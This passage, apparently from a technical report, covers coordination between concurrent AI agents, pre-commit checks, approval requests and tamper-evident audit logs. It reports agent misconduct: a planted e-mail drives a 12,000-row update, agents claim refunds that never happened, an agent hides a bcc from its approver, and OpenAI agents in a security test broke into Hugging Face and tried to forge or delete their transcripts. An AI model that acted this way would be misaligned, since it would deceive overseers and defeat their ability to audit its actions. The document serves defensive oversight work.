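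Splitting the work gives each agent its own records or files. This adds little overhead, but someone has to know beforehand what each agent will need to change. In a coding task that Mraz and colleagues describe, two agents had separate parts of a program, but both edited the same test file.

Agents can also work on separate copies and merge them at the end. Yang and colleagues cite CAID, a coding system that scored 63.3% when its agents had separate copies and 55.5% when they shared one workspace. A single agent scored 57.2%, so adding agents helped only when they were isolated. Conflicts in meaning, like the renamed function mentioned earlier, can still go undetected in the merge, and some live systems can't be copied at all.

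### The cost of long thinking time

Locks and version checks work well in databases because transactions are short. A lock held while an agent waits for a model's response keeps everyone else waiting, as in the long refund transaction described earlier. A version check lets both agents work at once, but if one agent's write fails after three minutes of model calls, it may have to make and pay for those calls again. Agents also tend to read widely, for example by listing a whole folder to find one file, which adds records to lock or check.

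Retries can fail repeatedly when many agents want the same record. In one of Khan's tests, 16 agents competed to write a single record and 85.6% of attempts met a conflict. If conflicts are independent, the chance of success within *K* attempts is:

1 − 0.856ᴷ

That is about 54% for five attempts (Khan's text gives 47%). An agent needs about 20 attempts to reach 95%. Real conflicts tend to come in bursts, so Khan recommends allowing at least twice as many attempts as the formula gives.

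### CoAgent's canary example

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured a conflict between two agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of servers. Each service there runs from an image, a packaged version of its program. A faulty update had left three services with a bad image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy that later receives a small share of real traffic, for one of the three, called `geo`. The run went as follows:

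1. Agent A lists the services and finds the three with the bad image.
2. At 4.5 seconds, agent B reads which image `geo` uses. It is still the bad one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, agent B creates the canary with that image.
4. At 8.2 seconds, agent A repairs the three services on its list, which doesn't include the canary.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. Running them one at a time would have prevented this, because B would have copied the repaired image if A had gone first, and A would have found and repaired the canary if B had gone first. Agent A's final check listed the canary, but the agent judged it to be outside its task. Nothing would have raised an alarm until the canary received customer traffic.

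The agents never wrote to the same service, so separate write permissions wouldn't have helped. A version check at each write could also miss the problem, because `geo` hadn't changed between when B read it and when B created the canary, and the three services hadn't changed when A made its repairs. The system would have had to treat A's list as something A had read, and check whether a new service now belonged on it.

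### How CoAgent repairs conflicts

CoAgent is software between the agents and their tools. Before the agents start, it gives each one a rank, and the final result should match what they would have produced by running one after another in that order. It applies three rules:

- Reads: an agent sees its own changes and those of lower-ranked agents, but not those of higher-ranked agents.
- Writes: a change takes effect immediately. If a lower-ranked agent writes late, CoAgent normally undoes the higher-ranked changes to that record, applies the late one and restores the correct order.
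- Notifications: if a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent sends the higher-ranked agent the new value. The model then decides which of its actions to correct, if any.

In the store credit example, the refund agent could have rank 1 and the credit agent rank 2. When the refund agent writes $75, the credit agent receives the new value and corrects its result from $110 to $85.

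Notifications go only from lower to higher ranks because two-way notifications might never stop. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and another must set *y* to half of *x*. Each write makes the other agent's result outdated, so both would keep updating their results forever. With ranks, the lower-ranked agent writes once, the higher-ranked agent adjusts its result, and both stop.

A write can be undone only if each tool declares what it reads and writes, saves what is needed to reverse the change, and provides an undo command. CoAgent holds back payments and e-mails, which have no undo command, until every lower-ranked agent has committed. Other changes are visible immediately, so a person could still act on a value that CoAgent later reverses.

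### CoAgent's results and costs

Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five server-repair tasks from existing tests and gave each a second agent whose work would conflict with the first agent's. They ran each pair ten times per method with a low-cost model, DeepSeek v4 flash. The table gives the times for the canary example and the average speeds for all ten pairs.

| Method | Canary example | Final image | Average speed, all pairs |
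|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Wrong | About 1.5 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Correct | 1.04 |
| Version checks, with a full restart on conflict | 63.7 s | Correct | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct | 1.4 |

With locks, the two agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and agent B had to start again. With version checks, B discarded about 32 seconds of work. With CoAgent, B received the new image name and corrected one field of the canary 6.4 seconds after A's repair.

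Across all ten pairs, uncoordinated agents produced a correct result in only 13% of trials. CoAgent came within about 5% of the result for running the agents one after the other and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Version checks with restarts used 1.83 times as many.

CoAgent still failed in 5 of 100 trials because an agent received a notification and wrongly judged that it didn't matter. The proof that CoAgent's results are serialisable doesn't cover these failures, because it holds only if agents judge notifications correctly and every tool declares its reads and writes accurately. The researchers also designed the conflicts themselves and tested only two agents at a time, so the speeds may not carry over to larger groups.

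Preparing the tools also adds to the cost. A separate agent built 25 of them during 71 server tasks. Twelve could write, and all 12 had a working reverse command. The working agent completed 63 tasks with these tools at a total cost of $0.64, compared with 45 tasks at $0.75 for an agent that used an ordinary command line. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the tool list, which helped the agent decide what to check. The result is therefore evidence that the tools are affordable, but not that CoAgent handles conflicts well.

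### Atomix's ordering rule

Atomix, the transaction runtime described earlier, makes the decision without relying on a model. It gives each transaction a number that fixes its place in the order. For each record *r*, it also keeps a marker called the frontier, which shows how far earlier work on that record has finished. A transaction *T* with number *e*(*T*) can commit only if:

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every record *r* that *T* read or changed

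Suppose the refund is transaction 7, the $10 credit is transaction 8, and the runtime holds both changes until commit. Both transactions have read a balance of $100. Transaction 8 may be ready first, but it waits until transaction 7 has finished with the record. After transaction 7 commits $75, the runtime detects that the balance transaction 8 read is out of date. It aborts transaction 8 and runs it again, and this time the agent reads $75 and writes $85. Transactions for other customers proceed without waiting.

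Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four agents on simulated shop orders. Some agents tried to cancel an order while others changed its address. They ran each method 100 times, with a fixed pause in place of the model's processing time.

| Method | Rule violations per run | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms |
| One lock for the whole workflow | 0 | 112 ms |
| Version check with retry | 0 | 0 ms |
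| A separate lock for each tool call | 4.91 | 0 ms |
| No coordination | 4.97 | 0 ms |

Locking each call separately was almost useless, because the agent released the lock after reading and took a new one to write. The workflow lock was safe, but it delayed agents working on different orders. Eight agents using a real model, GPT-4o-mini, caused 7 violations per run without coordination and none with Atomix.

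The researchers then removed parts of Atomix one at a time. Removing either the record of what each agent had read or the check for stale reads led to about 5 violations per run. Without separate frontiers for each record, the results were still correct, but the average wait rose to 113 ms. In this test, the version check provided the safety, and the ordering rule mainly saved time. That helps to explain why the ordinary version check did equally well on both measures in the table. Its disadvantage was rejected work, for which the paper gives two figures, 3 and 30 rejections per run. Atomix also has to repeat a transaction after a stale read, so conflicts still cause extra work even when the waiting time is zero. An agent that hangs can also hold up later work on the same record until the runtime stops waiting for it.

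### What S-Bus can and cannot see

Atomix depends on developers to list what each tool reads, but S-Bus, Khan's system, builds the list automatically. Agents read and write shared records through a web server, which logs the version of every record it sends to each agent. When an agent tries to write, the server checks all the versions in that agent's log. If any of those records has changed since the agent read it, the server rejects the write and the agent has to read again. In the example with customer 2054, S-Bus would reject the $25 credit because the payment record had changed.

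Khan tested this with four agents that designed a data system together, each writing one part and reading all four. With the check off, 590 of 639 writes relied on an outdated version of another part, compared with none of 638 when it was on. The check rejected about 15 writes per run. In a larger test, Khan compared S-Bus with versions built on PostgreSQL and Redis, another established database. Together, the three systems rejected all 427,308 conflicting writes, so a company may not need a new system to get this protection.

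The guarantee covers only reads that the server can observe, and an agent often uses information already in its conversation. In Khan's main measurement, only 26.1% of the records an agent referred to in a step had been fetched in that step. The log keeps earlier reads, and over a whole session it contained 99.8% of the records the agents said they had used. But the agents overstated what they had used, and Khan puts the real coverage below 70%. S-Bus also doesn't detect new records that would have matched an earlier search, so it could miss a case like the canary.

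Preventing stale writes didn't always improve the finished work. In 600 trials where each agent had its own record, the results were coherent whether the agents had fresh or stale information. When several agents wrote to a single shared text, Khan found contradictions in every result with the stale-write check on and in 85.6% with it off. The check made contradictions more common because it preserved every agent's contribution, including the incompatible ones. Language models judged the quality of these results, so the comparison is less certain than the counts of stale writes.

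### Retry or repair?

Researchers disagree about what should happen after software finds a conflict. A database aborts one transaction and runs it again. Mraz and colleagues argue that requiring serialisable results doesn't suit agents, whose tasks are long and often start other tasks. They propose that software record everything an agent reads and writes, and that the agent then repair only the work affected by a conflict. The result would have to satisfy stated rules, such as a program passing its tests.

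Their experiments offer little support for the repair step, which they haven't built. They ran four coding tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In the easiest, agents corrected earlier faults without coordination, and the work took less than half as long in the best case. In two others, every plan was defective, however the agents ran it. In the fourth, running agents in parallel caused stale reads and overwritten files. The researchers returned the failed plan to the planning model, which added the missing dependencies. The new plan succeeded and was 1.23 times faster than running the steps one by one. This result supports putting conflicting steps in the right order rather than letting agents repair conflicts afterwards.

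CoAgent provides better evidence for repair, since it was much faster than full restarts on the same tasks. The evidence for retrying is stronger on safety, because S-Bus and Atomix let no detectable conflict through in their tests and their checks don't depend on a model's judgement. But those tests mostly used short steps or simulated pauses, so they are weaker evidence of how much time is lost when an agent has to repeat an hour of work. Yang and colleagues doubt that better models will make such controls unnecessary, because models behave unpredictably and conflicts become more likely as agents are added. They also argue that ordinary locks and transactions need changes to suit agents.

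The time needed to repeat the work is a reasonable basis for choosing between restarting a task and correcting it. If a refund takes the model 20 seconds, the company loses little by rejecting a stale write and starting again. If an agent has spent an hour repairing servers, correcting one field saves more time. Even then, a program should check the corrected result against the company's rules, because the agent may have dismissed a notification that mattered. There is less disagreement about payments, which both Atomix and CoAgent hold back until earlier conflicting work has finished.

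### A test that forces an overlap

Two agents may run side by side for weeks without reading the same record at the wrong moment, so an operator has to create the overlap. On a copy of the database, the runtime pauses each agent after its first read and lets both continue only when both have read. The pause needs a time limit, because a lock may correctly prevent the second agent from reading at all. The operator tests these cases:

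1. Both agents change the $100 credit. Repeat with the writes in the opposite order. The credit must end at $85 each time.
2. One agent prepares a payment and the other a credit for the same double charge. The customer must receive $25 in total.
3. One agent lists the unpaid refunds, and another then adds a refund that belongs on the list. The result must match what the agents would have produced one after the other, in either order.
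4. An agent reads a record, works on something else for several steps, and then uses the old value from its conversation after another agent has changed the record. The runtime must reject the write or make the agent correct it.
5. Two agents read the same two records and then try to change them in opposite orders. Both must finish, without an endless wait or endless retries.

The script records the final data, the time, the tokens and the number of retries. The operator then turns the protection off and repeats the first case. The credit should now be wrong. If it still ends at $85, the agents probably didn't overlap.

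If a model decides how to repair conflicts and gets 5% of them wrong, the operator needs about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

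## Checking and confirming changes before they take effect

Agents can refund the wrong invoices even if they never overwrite each other's changes. Before a change becomes final, a program can test it against rules, a model can review it, and a person can approve or reject it.

### Automatic checks on the proposed change

A program can check the most after the agent has finished its writes in a transaction or an isolated copy and before anything is committed. In the refund task, the company could use four kinds of check. The table applies them to a correct run, the 12,000-row update that a planted e-mail caused, and a run that gives $25 refunds to 40 customers who were never charged twice.

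| Check | Correct run | 12,000-row update | 40 wrong customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint: each refund is above zero and no larger than the invoice | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Balance: the new ledger lines add up to the pending payments | Passes | Passes, because both are zero | Passes |
| Limit: at most 40 invoices and $1,000 | Passes | Refused | Passes |
| Result condition: the changed invoices are exactly those with a double charge | Passes | Refused | Refused |

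Only the result condition catches the 40 wrong refunds. The company can write it as a query that lists every changed invoice without a double charge:

```
SELECT invoice_id FROM changed_invoices
EXCEPT
SELECT invoice_id FROM double_charges;
```

The first table comes from the difference report, and the second from billing records that the agent can't edit. Running the query with the tables swapped lists the refunds the agent missed. If either query returns a row, the program blocks the commit.

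A company that can compute the full list of double charges hardly needs an agent to choose which invoices to refund, only to read and answer the complaints. Many tasks have no such list. Billing records don't show, for example, whose goods arrived damaged. The company can still limit the number and size of refunds for damaged goods, but it can't query its records to find out which customers are owed one.

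A limit can still prevent a large loss, as in the mass-deletion test of *Cordon* mentioned earlier. The clean-up command produced a longer list of pending deletions than the policy allowed, so Cordon discarded the list and the real files stayed in place.

This limit counts files regardless of their importance, so a command that deletes only the refund ledger would pass. The operator also has to set the limit before the run, for example based on the 40 complaints, and store it where the agent can't change it. If the limit is too low, the check blocks legitimate work.

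### Checks made by models

Some checks are hard to write as a query, such as whether a confirmation e-mail answers the customer's complaint. An operator can ask a model to make them, but the model may rely on the same false information as the agent. In the false-data tests described earlier, a second model missed 94 of 108 attacks.

Sun and colleagues built a data-analysis agent with a more elaborate check. The agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result, and it tries again if the code fails, if a model's review finds a fault, or if a confidence test fails. The confidence test uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each token of a piece of code *y*, given the preceding text *c*:

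conf(*y* | *c*) = exp( (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *c*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁) )

Here *n* is the number of tokens, so the result is a kind of average probability per token. The software calculates it twice, with and without the evidence from the data in *c*. If removing the evidence barely changes the confidence, the code probably isn't based on that evidence.

Suppose the agent writes a filter that selects invoices with two equal charges. A model gives the filter a confidence of 0.30 without the evidence and 0.85 with it. If the software subtracts one from the other, the difference is 0.55, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.50 for code. If the confidence without the evidence had been 0.80, the difference would be 0.05, and the agent would have to try again.

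This test can't detect false evidence. If a planted e-mail supplies a payment account, code that uses the account may pass because it depends heavily on the e-mail.

The researchers report a 10.6% improvement over existing agents. This is the percentage-point gap on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, where their agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0%, both using Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. With GLM-5.2, the gap was 3.2 points. The score measures how well the agents did the tasks, and the experiments didn't count how many harmful writes the checks prevented. The researchers didn't test the agent with only the confidence test removed, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

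### What a confirmation request should contain

People can approve harmful changes because the approval request doesn't show what the changes will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in production tools show only a raw command on a single line.

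A more useful request for the refund task might look like this:

```
Target:            PRODUCTION billing database
Requested by:      refund agent, run 77, started by the finance manager
Changes:           40 invoices from "paid" to "refunded"; 40 ledger lines added
Other changes:     none
Cannot be undone:  40 payments of $25 ($1,000 in total); 40 e-mails
Source of values:  39 payment accounts from company records, 1 from an e-mail
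Valid until:       14:30, or until a listed record changes
```

The reviewer can open the full list of invoices from this summary, and can see from the line about sources which payment to check first. The target and the list of changes would also have helped at DataTalks.Club, where Grigorev approved a `destroy` command that he thought would remove only duplicates. Seeing the live database on the list would have given him a reason to stop.

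*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. It recommends that permission systems show more clearly whether an action can be reversed, and let users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. If a clerk refuses a payment because the customer is owed nothing, the agent shouldn't try another account.

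Software should generate the approval request from the actual tool call, because the agent's own description may be wrong or incomplete. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested this with 15 language models as approvers. In one example, a user asked the agent to e-mail a report to a manager, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the e-mail based on the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all 15 refused when they saw the actual recipients.

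Basing requests on the actual call raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The experiment didn't include human approvers, so it doesn't show how much people would benefit.

### Binding the approval to one exact change

An approval should cover only the change that the reviewer saw. Under European payment rules, the code a customer uses to authorise an online payment is linked to the amount and the recipient, and changing either invalidates the code. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same principle to agents, and add that a compromised agent must not be able to produce its own approval. An approval therefore shouldn't arrive through a mailbox or chat that the agent can write to.

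For the refund task, the process could work as follows:

1. The runtime writes the complete change in a standard format, Δ. It includes the target, the invoices, the amounts, the accounts and the version number of each record.
2. It calculates a digest *h* = H(Δ), a short value that in practice changes whenever any part of Δ changes.
3. The approval system stores *h* with the reviewer's name, an expiry time and a number that permits one use.
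4. Just before the commit, the runtime writes out the change again as Δ′ and continues only if H(Δ′) = *h* and the approval is unused and still valid.

If a clerk edits an invoice after the reviewer has approved the list, the version number changes and the digests no longer match. This would cancel all 40 refunds, so it may be better to calculate a separate digest for each refund. The reviewer would still read one list, but a changed invoice would cancel only its own refund.

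*Cordon* similarly limits each approval to one object, action, recipient and time window. Some agent runtimes let an action change after it is approved. Kodathala and colleagues found this in four of the eight runtimes where they could test for it.

### When to ask for approval

The operator also has to decide how often the agent should ask. With four writes for each customer, the refund task offers these choices:

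| When the agent asks | Number of requests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before every write | 160 | The reviewer gets tired, and no request shows the whole job |
| Once, before the task commits | 1, with a list of 40 refunds | An early mistake can spoil all the work before anyone sees it |
| Before irreversible actions only | 80, or 1 if the runtime holds them all until the end | Nobody reviews wrong values in the records |

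For long tasks, an operator can ask for confirmation at a few chosen points. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that 81% of 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end. The intermediate checks saved the most time when the agent had made an early mistake. In the refund task, the agent could ask for approval of the 40 invoice numbers before preparing any payments.

People may also read plans more carefully than commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Closer reading may not be the reason for this difference, since people may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another method.

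Standing permission rules reduce the number of approval requests but can weaken protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

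The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60% of the unrequested actions went through, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants approved 133 and the other 15 ran automatically. The two designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why people who got fewer requests approved more of the unrequested actions.

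### How closely people read requests

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

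Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard about and how many requests they saw. Developers who inspected line-by-line differences in code were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to databases or production settings without close review. This fits the case for showing exact differences, although careful people may simply be more likely to inspect them.

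In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own data may do better. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product.

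Users also have to attend to requests and warnings while doing their main task. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants use simulated agents, all manipulated by an attacker, for work such as choosing job candidates and answering e-mails. Each participant completed three of nine scenarios with one of three warnings. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual and, if so, what.

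| Warning | Noticed something unusual | Identified the attack correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | Not given here |
| An alert that interrupted the work | 25.0% | 17.2% |

The interrupting alert helped most when people could easily check the output. In the cover-letter task, 6.3% of people noticed a problem with the initial notice and 40% with the alert, but in the e-mail task the increase was only from 9.3% to 15%. For a refund, the confirmation request could show the two charges side by side so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for them.

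Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in their results, so these figures are less precise than they look. They measured whether people noticed a manipulated agent, not whether people refused a specific write.

### An example with 200 requests a day

Suppose an agent sends a clerk 200 approval requests a day. One is harmful, and the clerk reads a tenth of them closely. The chance of stopping the harmful action is:

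P(stopped) = P(shown) × P(read closely) × P(recognised)

If the clerk recognises every harmful request that he reads closely, the chance that he stops a harmful request is 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 10%. Over 20 working days, an average of 18 harmful actions go through. If he recognises only half of the harmful requests he reads closely, the chance falls to 5%, and an average of 19 go through.

Suppose software approves most actions and shows the clerk only ten a day, all of which he reads closely. If the harmful action is among the ten 80% of the time and he recognises half of the harmful actions he reads, his chance of catching it is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5, or 40%. If the software includes the harmful action only 10% of the time, the chance is back to 5%.

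A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but a perfect reviewer in this example would approve 199 of 200, or 99.5%. To find out whether people read the requests, researchers have to insert harmful ones, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

### Fewer requests and automatic approval

Many users already avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that automatically approved some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Without automatic review, these users may have no review at all.

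In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for several Claude Code subscriptions. A classifier model checks each tool call, lets safe actions proceed and blocks those it flags as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed. Requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a tired reviewer adds very little as a second check.

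The main objection to automatic approval is that it replaces the reviewer's errors with the classifier's. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intention is unclear or when it knows too little about the environment. Both were true in some of the accidents described earlier. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted a disk without finding out what was on it.

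The measured error rates depend heavily on the test:

| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Harmful actions it missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester experiment | 11% |
| Deliberate attacks, after improvements | 7%, down from 12% |
| Anthropic's earlier test with real actions that went too far | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous server-administration scenarios | 81% |

The 17% comes from Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article that cites Anthropic's data. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the 81% and explains that many risky changes were file edits that bypassed the classifier. That account is second-hand, and the 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work because the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous. Still, an agent with write access often faces ambiguous cases, and a good result on obviously dangerous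 commands is weak evidence of how well the safeguard handles those cases.

A classifier can also repeat the same mistake for every user with a similar task. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In the refund task, the company could let software approve reversible changes on an isolated copy and refuse anything over the limits, and have a clerk read a single list of payments before they go out.

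### Testing with seeded bad changes

An operator can measure these checks by inserting known bad changes into otherwise normal work. Like the earlier tests, this one needs a copy of the database and dummy services. The reviewers should know that such tests take place but not when. The bad changes could include:

1. An update that marks all 12,000 invoices as paid.
2. Refunds to 40 customers who were never charged twice.
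3. One wrong invoice in an otherwise correct list of 40.
4. A correct list sent to production instead of the test system.
5. A correct payment with an account number taken from an e-mail.
6. A change to an amount after approval, and a second use of the same approval.
7. An edit by a clerk between the approval and the commit.

Automatic checks should stop the first and the last two every time. They should also stop the second and third if the company has an independent list of double charges. The operator records whether the model, the reviewer or nobody stopped the others. The operator then repeats the test with one check turned off at a time to find out how much each contributes.

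The test should include some bad changes late in a long session, when the testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer of them. The operator should also add correct but unusual refunds, such as two genuine double charges for one customer, and count how many the checks reject. Reviewers who catch all 20 bad changes in a test could still miss about 14% in the long run, so the operator needs to repeat the test regularly and include new kinds of mistake.

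## Keeping an audit log that can be trusted

Some wrong refunds will get past every rule and reviewer. If a customer complains a month later, the company has to find out which agent made the refund, what it changed and who approved it. To do this, it needs an audit log, a lasting record of every write. Each entry must contain enough detail to explain the write and reverse it. The company must also be able to tell whether someone has altered the log or left something out.

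### What an entry contains

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype recorder that stores, for each action, the call the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the software versions, and any agent that delegated the work.

For a refund, the effects should include the old values, so that staff can restore them. The entry also needs the idempotency key, so that a reader can distinguish a retry from a second refund. A full entry for invoice 9302, which the agent refunded with the narrow `refund_invoice` tool, might look like this:

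```
{
  "entry": 412,
  "time": "2026-10-05T10:42:07Z",
  "agent": "refund-agent 2.3",
  "on_behalf_of": "finance manager",
  "delegated_by": null,
  "task": "run 77: refund double charges",
  "tool": "refund_invoice",
  "arguments": {"invoice_id": 9302},
  "inputs": ["complaint e-mail 88, hash 5d1c...",
             "billing record ch_58213, version 3"],
  "checks": "refund rules, version 12: passed",
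  "approval": {"by": "clerk 14", "change_digest": "a90e..."},
  "changes": [
    {"record": "invoice 9302", "field": "status",
     "before": "paid", "after": "refunded"},
    {"record": "ledger line 6021",
     "before": null, "after": "refund of $25"}
  ],
  "idempotency_key": "refund:ch_58213",
  "result": "committed; payment of $25 queued",
  "previous_hash": "c71b..."
}
```

The payment gets its own entry later, with the same key and the payment service's reference number.

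Separate fields also make the log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for one policy check, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search by field returned only the correct match. The researchers had planted the incidents and written the queries themselves, so investigators of real incidents may see a smaller benefit.

### Why the model's account is not enough

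The result recorded in a log entry has to come from the system that made the change, because agents sometimes report refunds that never happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the log. That reasoning differs between providers and model versions, and some providers' contracts may forbid storing it.

An agent may also be able to tamper with the log. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) summarises an independent investigation that documented the agents' attempts to forge, edit or delete parts of their transcripts. The agent therefore shouldn't have permission to change the log.

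### A chain of three entries

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which allows new entries but blocks edits and deletions, though an administrator may be able to turn this restriction off. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the agent systems it surveyed had records that could reveal tampering.

A hash is a digest like the one that binds an approval to one exact change. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so its own hash depends on everything that precedes it:

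*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, and ‖ means that the two values are joined. A toy version of the formula multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the invoice number and the amount, and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice 9302, $25 | 7 × 0 + 9302 + 25 = 9327 | 327 |
| 2 | Invoice 4410, $25 | 7 × 327 + 4410 + 25 = 6724 | 724 |
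| 3 | Invoice 6128, $25 | 7 × 724 + 6128 + 25 = 11221 | 221 |

Suppose an outside auditor keeps a copy of the last hash, 221, and someone then tampers with the log:

| Change | Check of the chain alone | Comparison with the auditor's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 2 to $20 | Fails, because entry 2 now gives 719 instead of 724 | Not needed |
| Delete entry 2 | Fails, because entry 3 now gives 442 instead of 221 | Not needed |
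| Delete entry 3 | Passes | Fails, because the log ends at 724 |
| Edit entry 2 to $20 and recalculate every later hash | Passes | Fails, because the log ends at 186 |

The complete rewrite passes the first check because the forged chain is consistent. The auditor's copy shows that the history has changed, but not which refund was altered. If the auditor had kept all three hashes, the first would still match and the second wouldn't, which would point to entry 2.

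With the toy formula, it is easy to find a different entry with the same hash. For example, a $20 refund of invoice 4415 also gives 724. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such an entry.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only the edit and the deletion of the last entry.

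Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, keeps such a chain away from the agent's machine. Its checking function reports the first break and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong link or altered content. Another function returns the latest hash so the operator can store it elsewhere. Kodathala acknowledges that without that copy, someone with full access to the database could rewrite the whole log undetected.

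### Merkle trees and outside copies

To check one old entry in a chain against an outside hash, an auditor has to recalculate every link in between. A Merkle tree shortens this:

1. The software hashes each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats step 2 until one hash, the root, is left.

With 40 refund entries, an auditor who holds the root hash can check any one entry using six other hashes, so the company doesn't have to show the auditor the other 39 customers' refunds.

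*Agent Flight Recorder* builds a tree for every 100 entries and links the trees in a chain of their own:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

*M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, and *R*ₜ is the value sent to an outside party. If someone removes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches. With the trees, the recorder detected every edit and deletion in the test, including those at the end of the log. It needed the outside copy to detect a fork, in which the operator shows two people different versions of the log.

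The outside party must hold a copy that the company's administrators can't change. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and they recommend a public blockchain when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on anyone to trust. If two companies have agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain.

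An outside copy protects only the entries that existed when the company sent it, and it doesn't guarantee that those entries are true. As Brömme points out, a compromised logging program could replace the real message with a harmless one before computing the hash.

A digital signature shows which key signed an entry, but the holder of that key can sign a false entry. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), who describes *NovaFabric*, a system for recording agents' runs, states that no later check would detect this. The user signatures in Kodathala's gateway have a further limit. The gateway holds the same secret keys as the users and could produce valid signatures itself, so the signatures can convince the operator but not an outsider who distrusts the operator.

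### What the protection costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured each layer with 10,000 simulated actions:

| Recorder | Median time per entry | Slowest 1% of entries take at least | Storage per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 bytes |
| Separate fields in a compact format | 6 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 bytes |
| With a hash chain | 48 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle trees | 49 µs | 4 ms | 512 bytes |
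| With blockchain copies | 48 µs | 30 ms | 512 bytes |

The full recorder took about 27 microseconds longer than the plain log. The paper describes the added time as 48 microseconds, but that is the total. The 30 milliseconds come from every hundredth entry, when the recorder builds a tree and signs a transaction. Even that is short compared with a model call that takes seconds.

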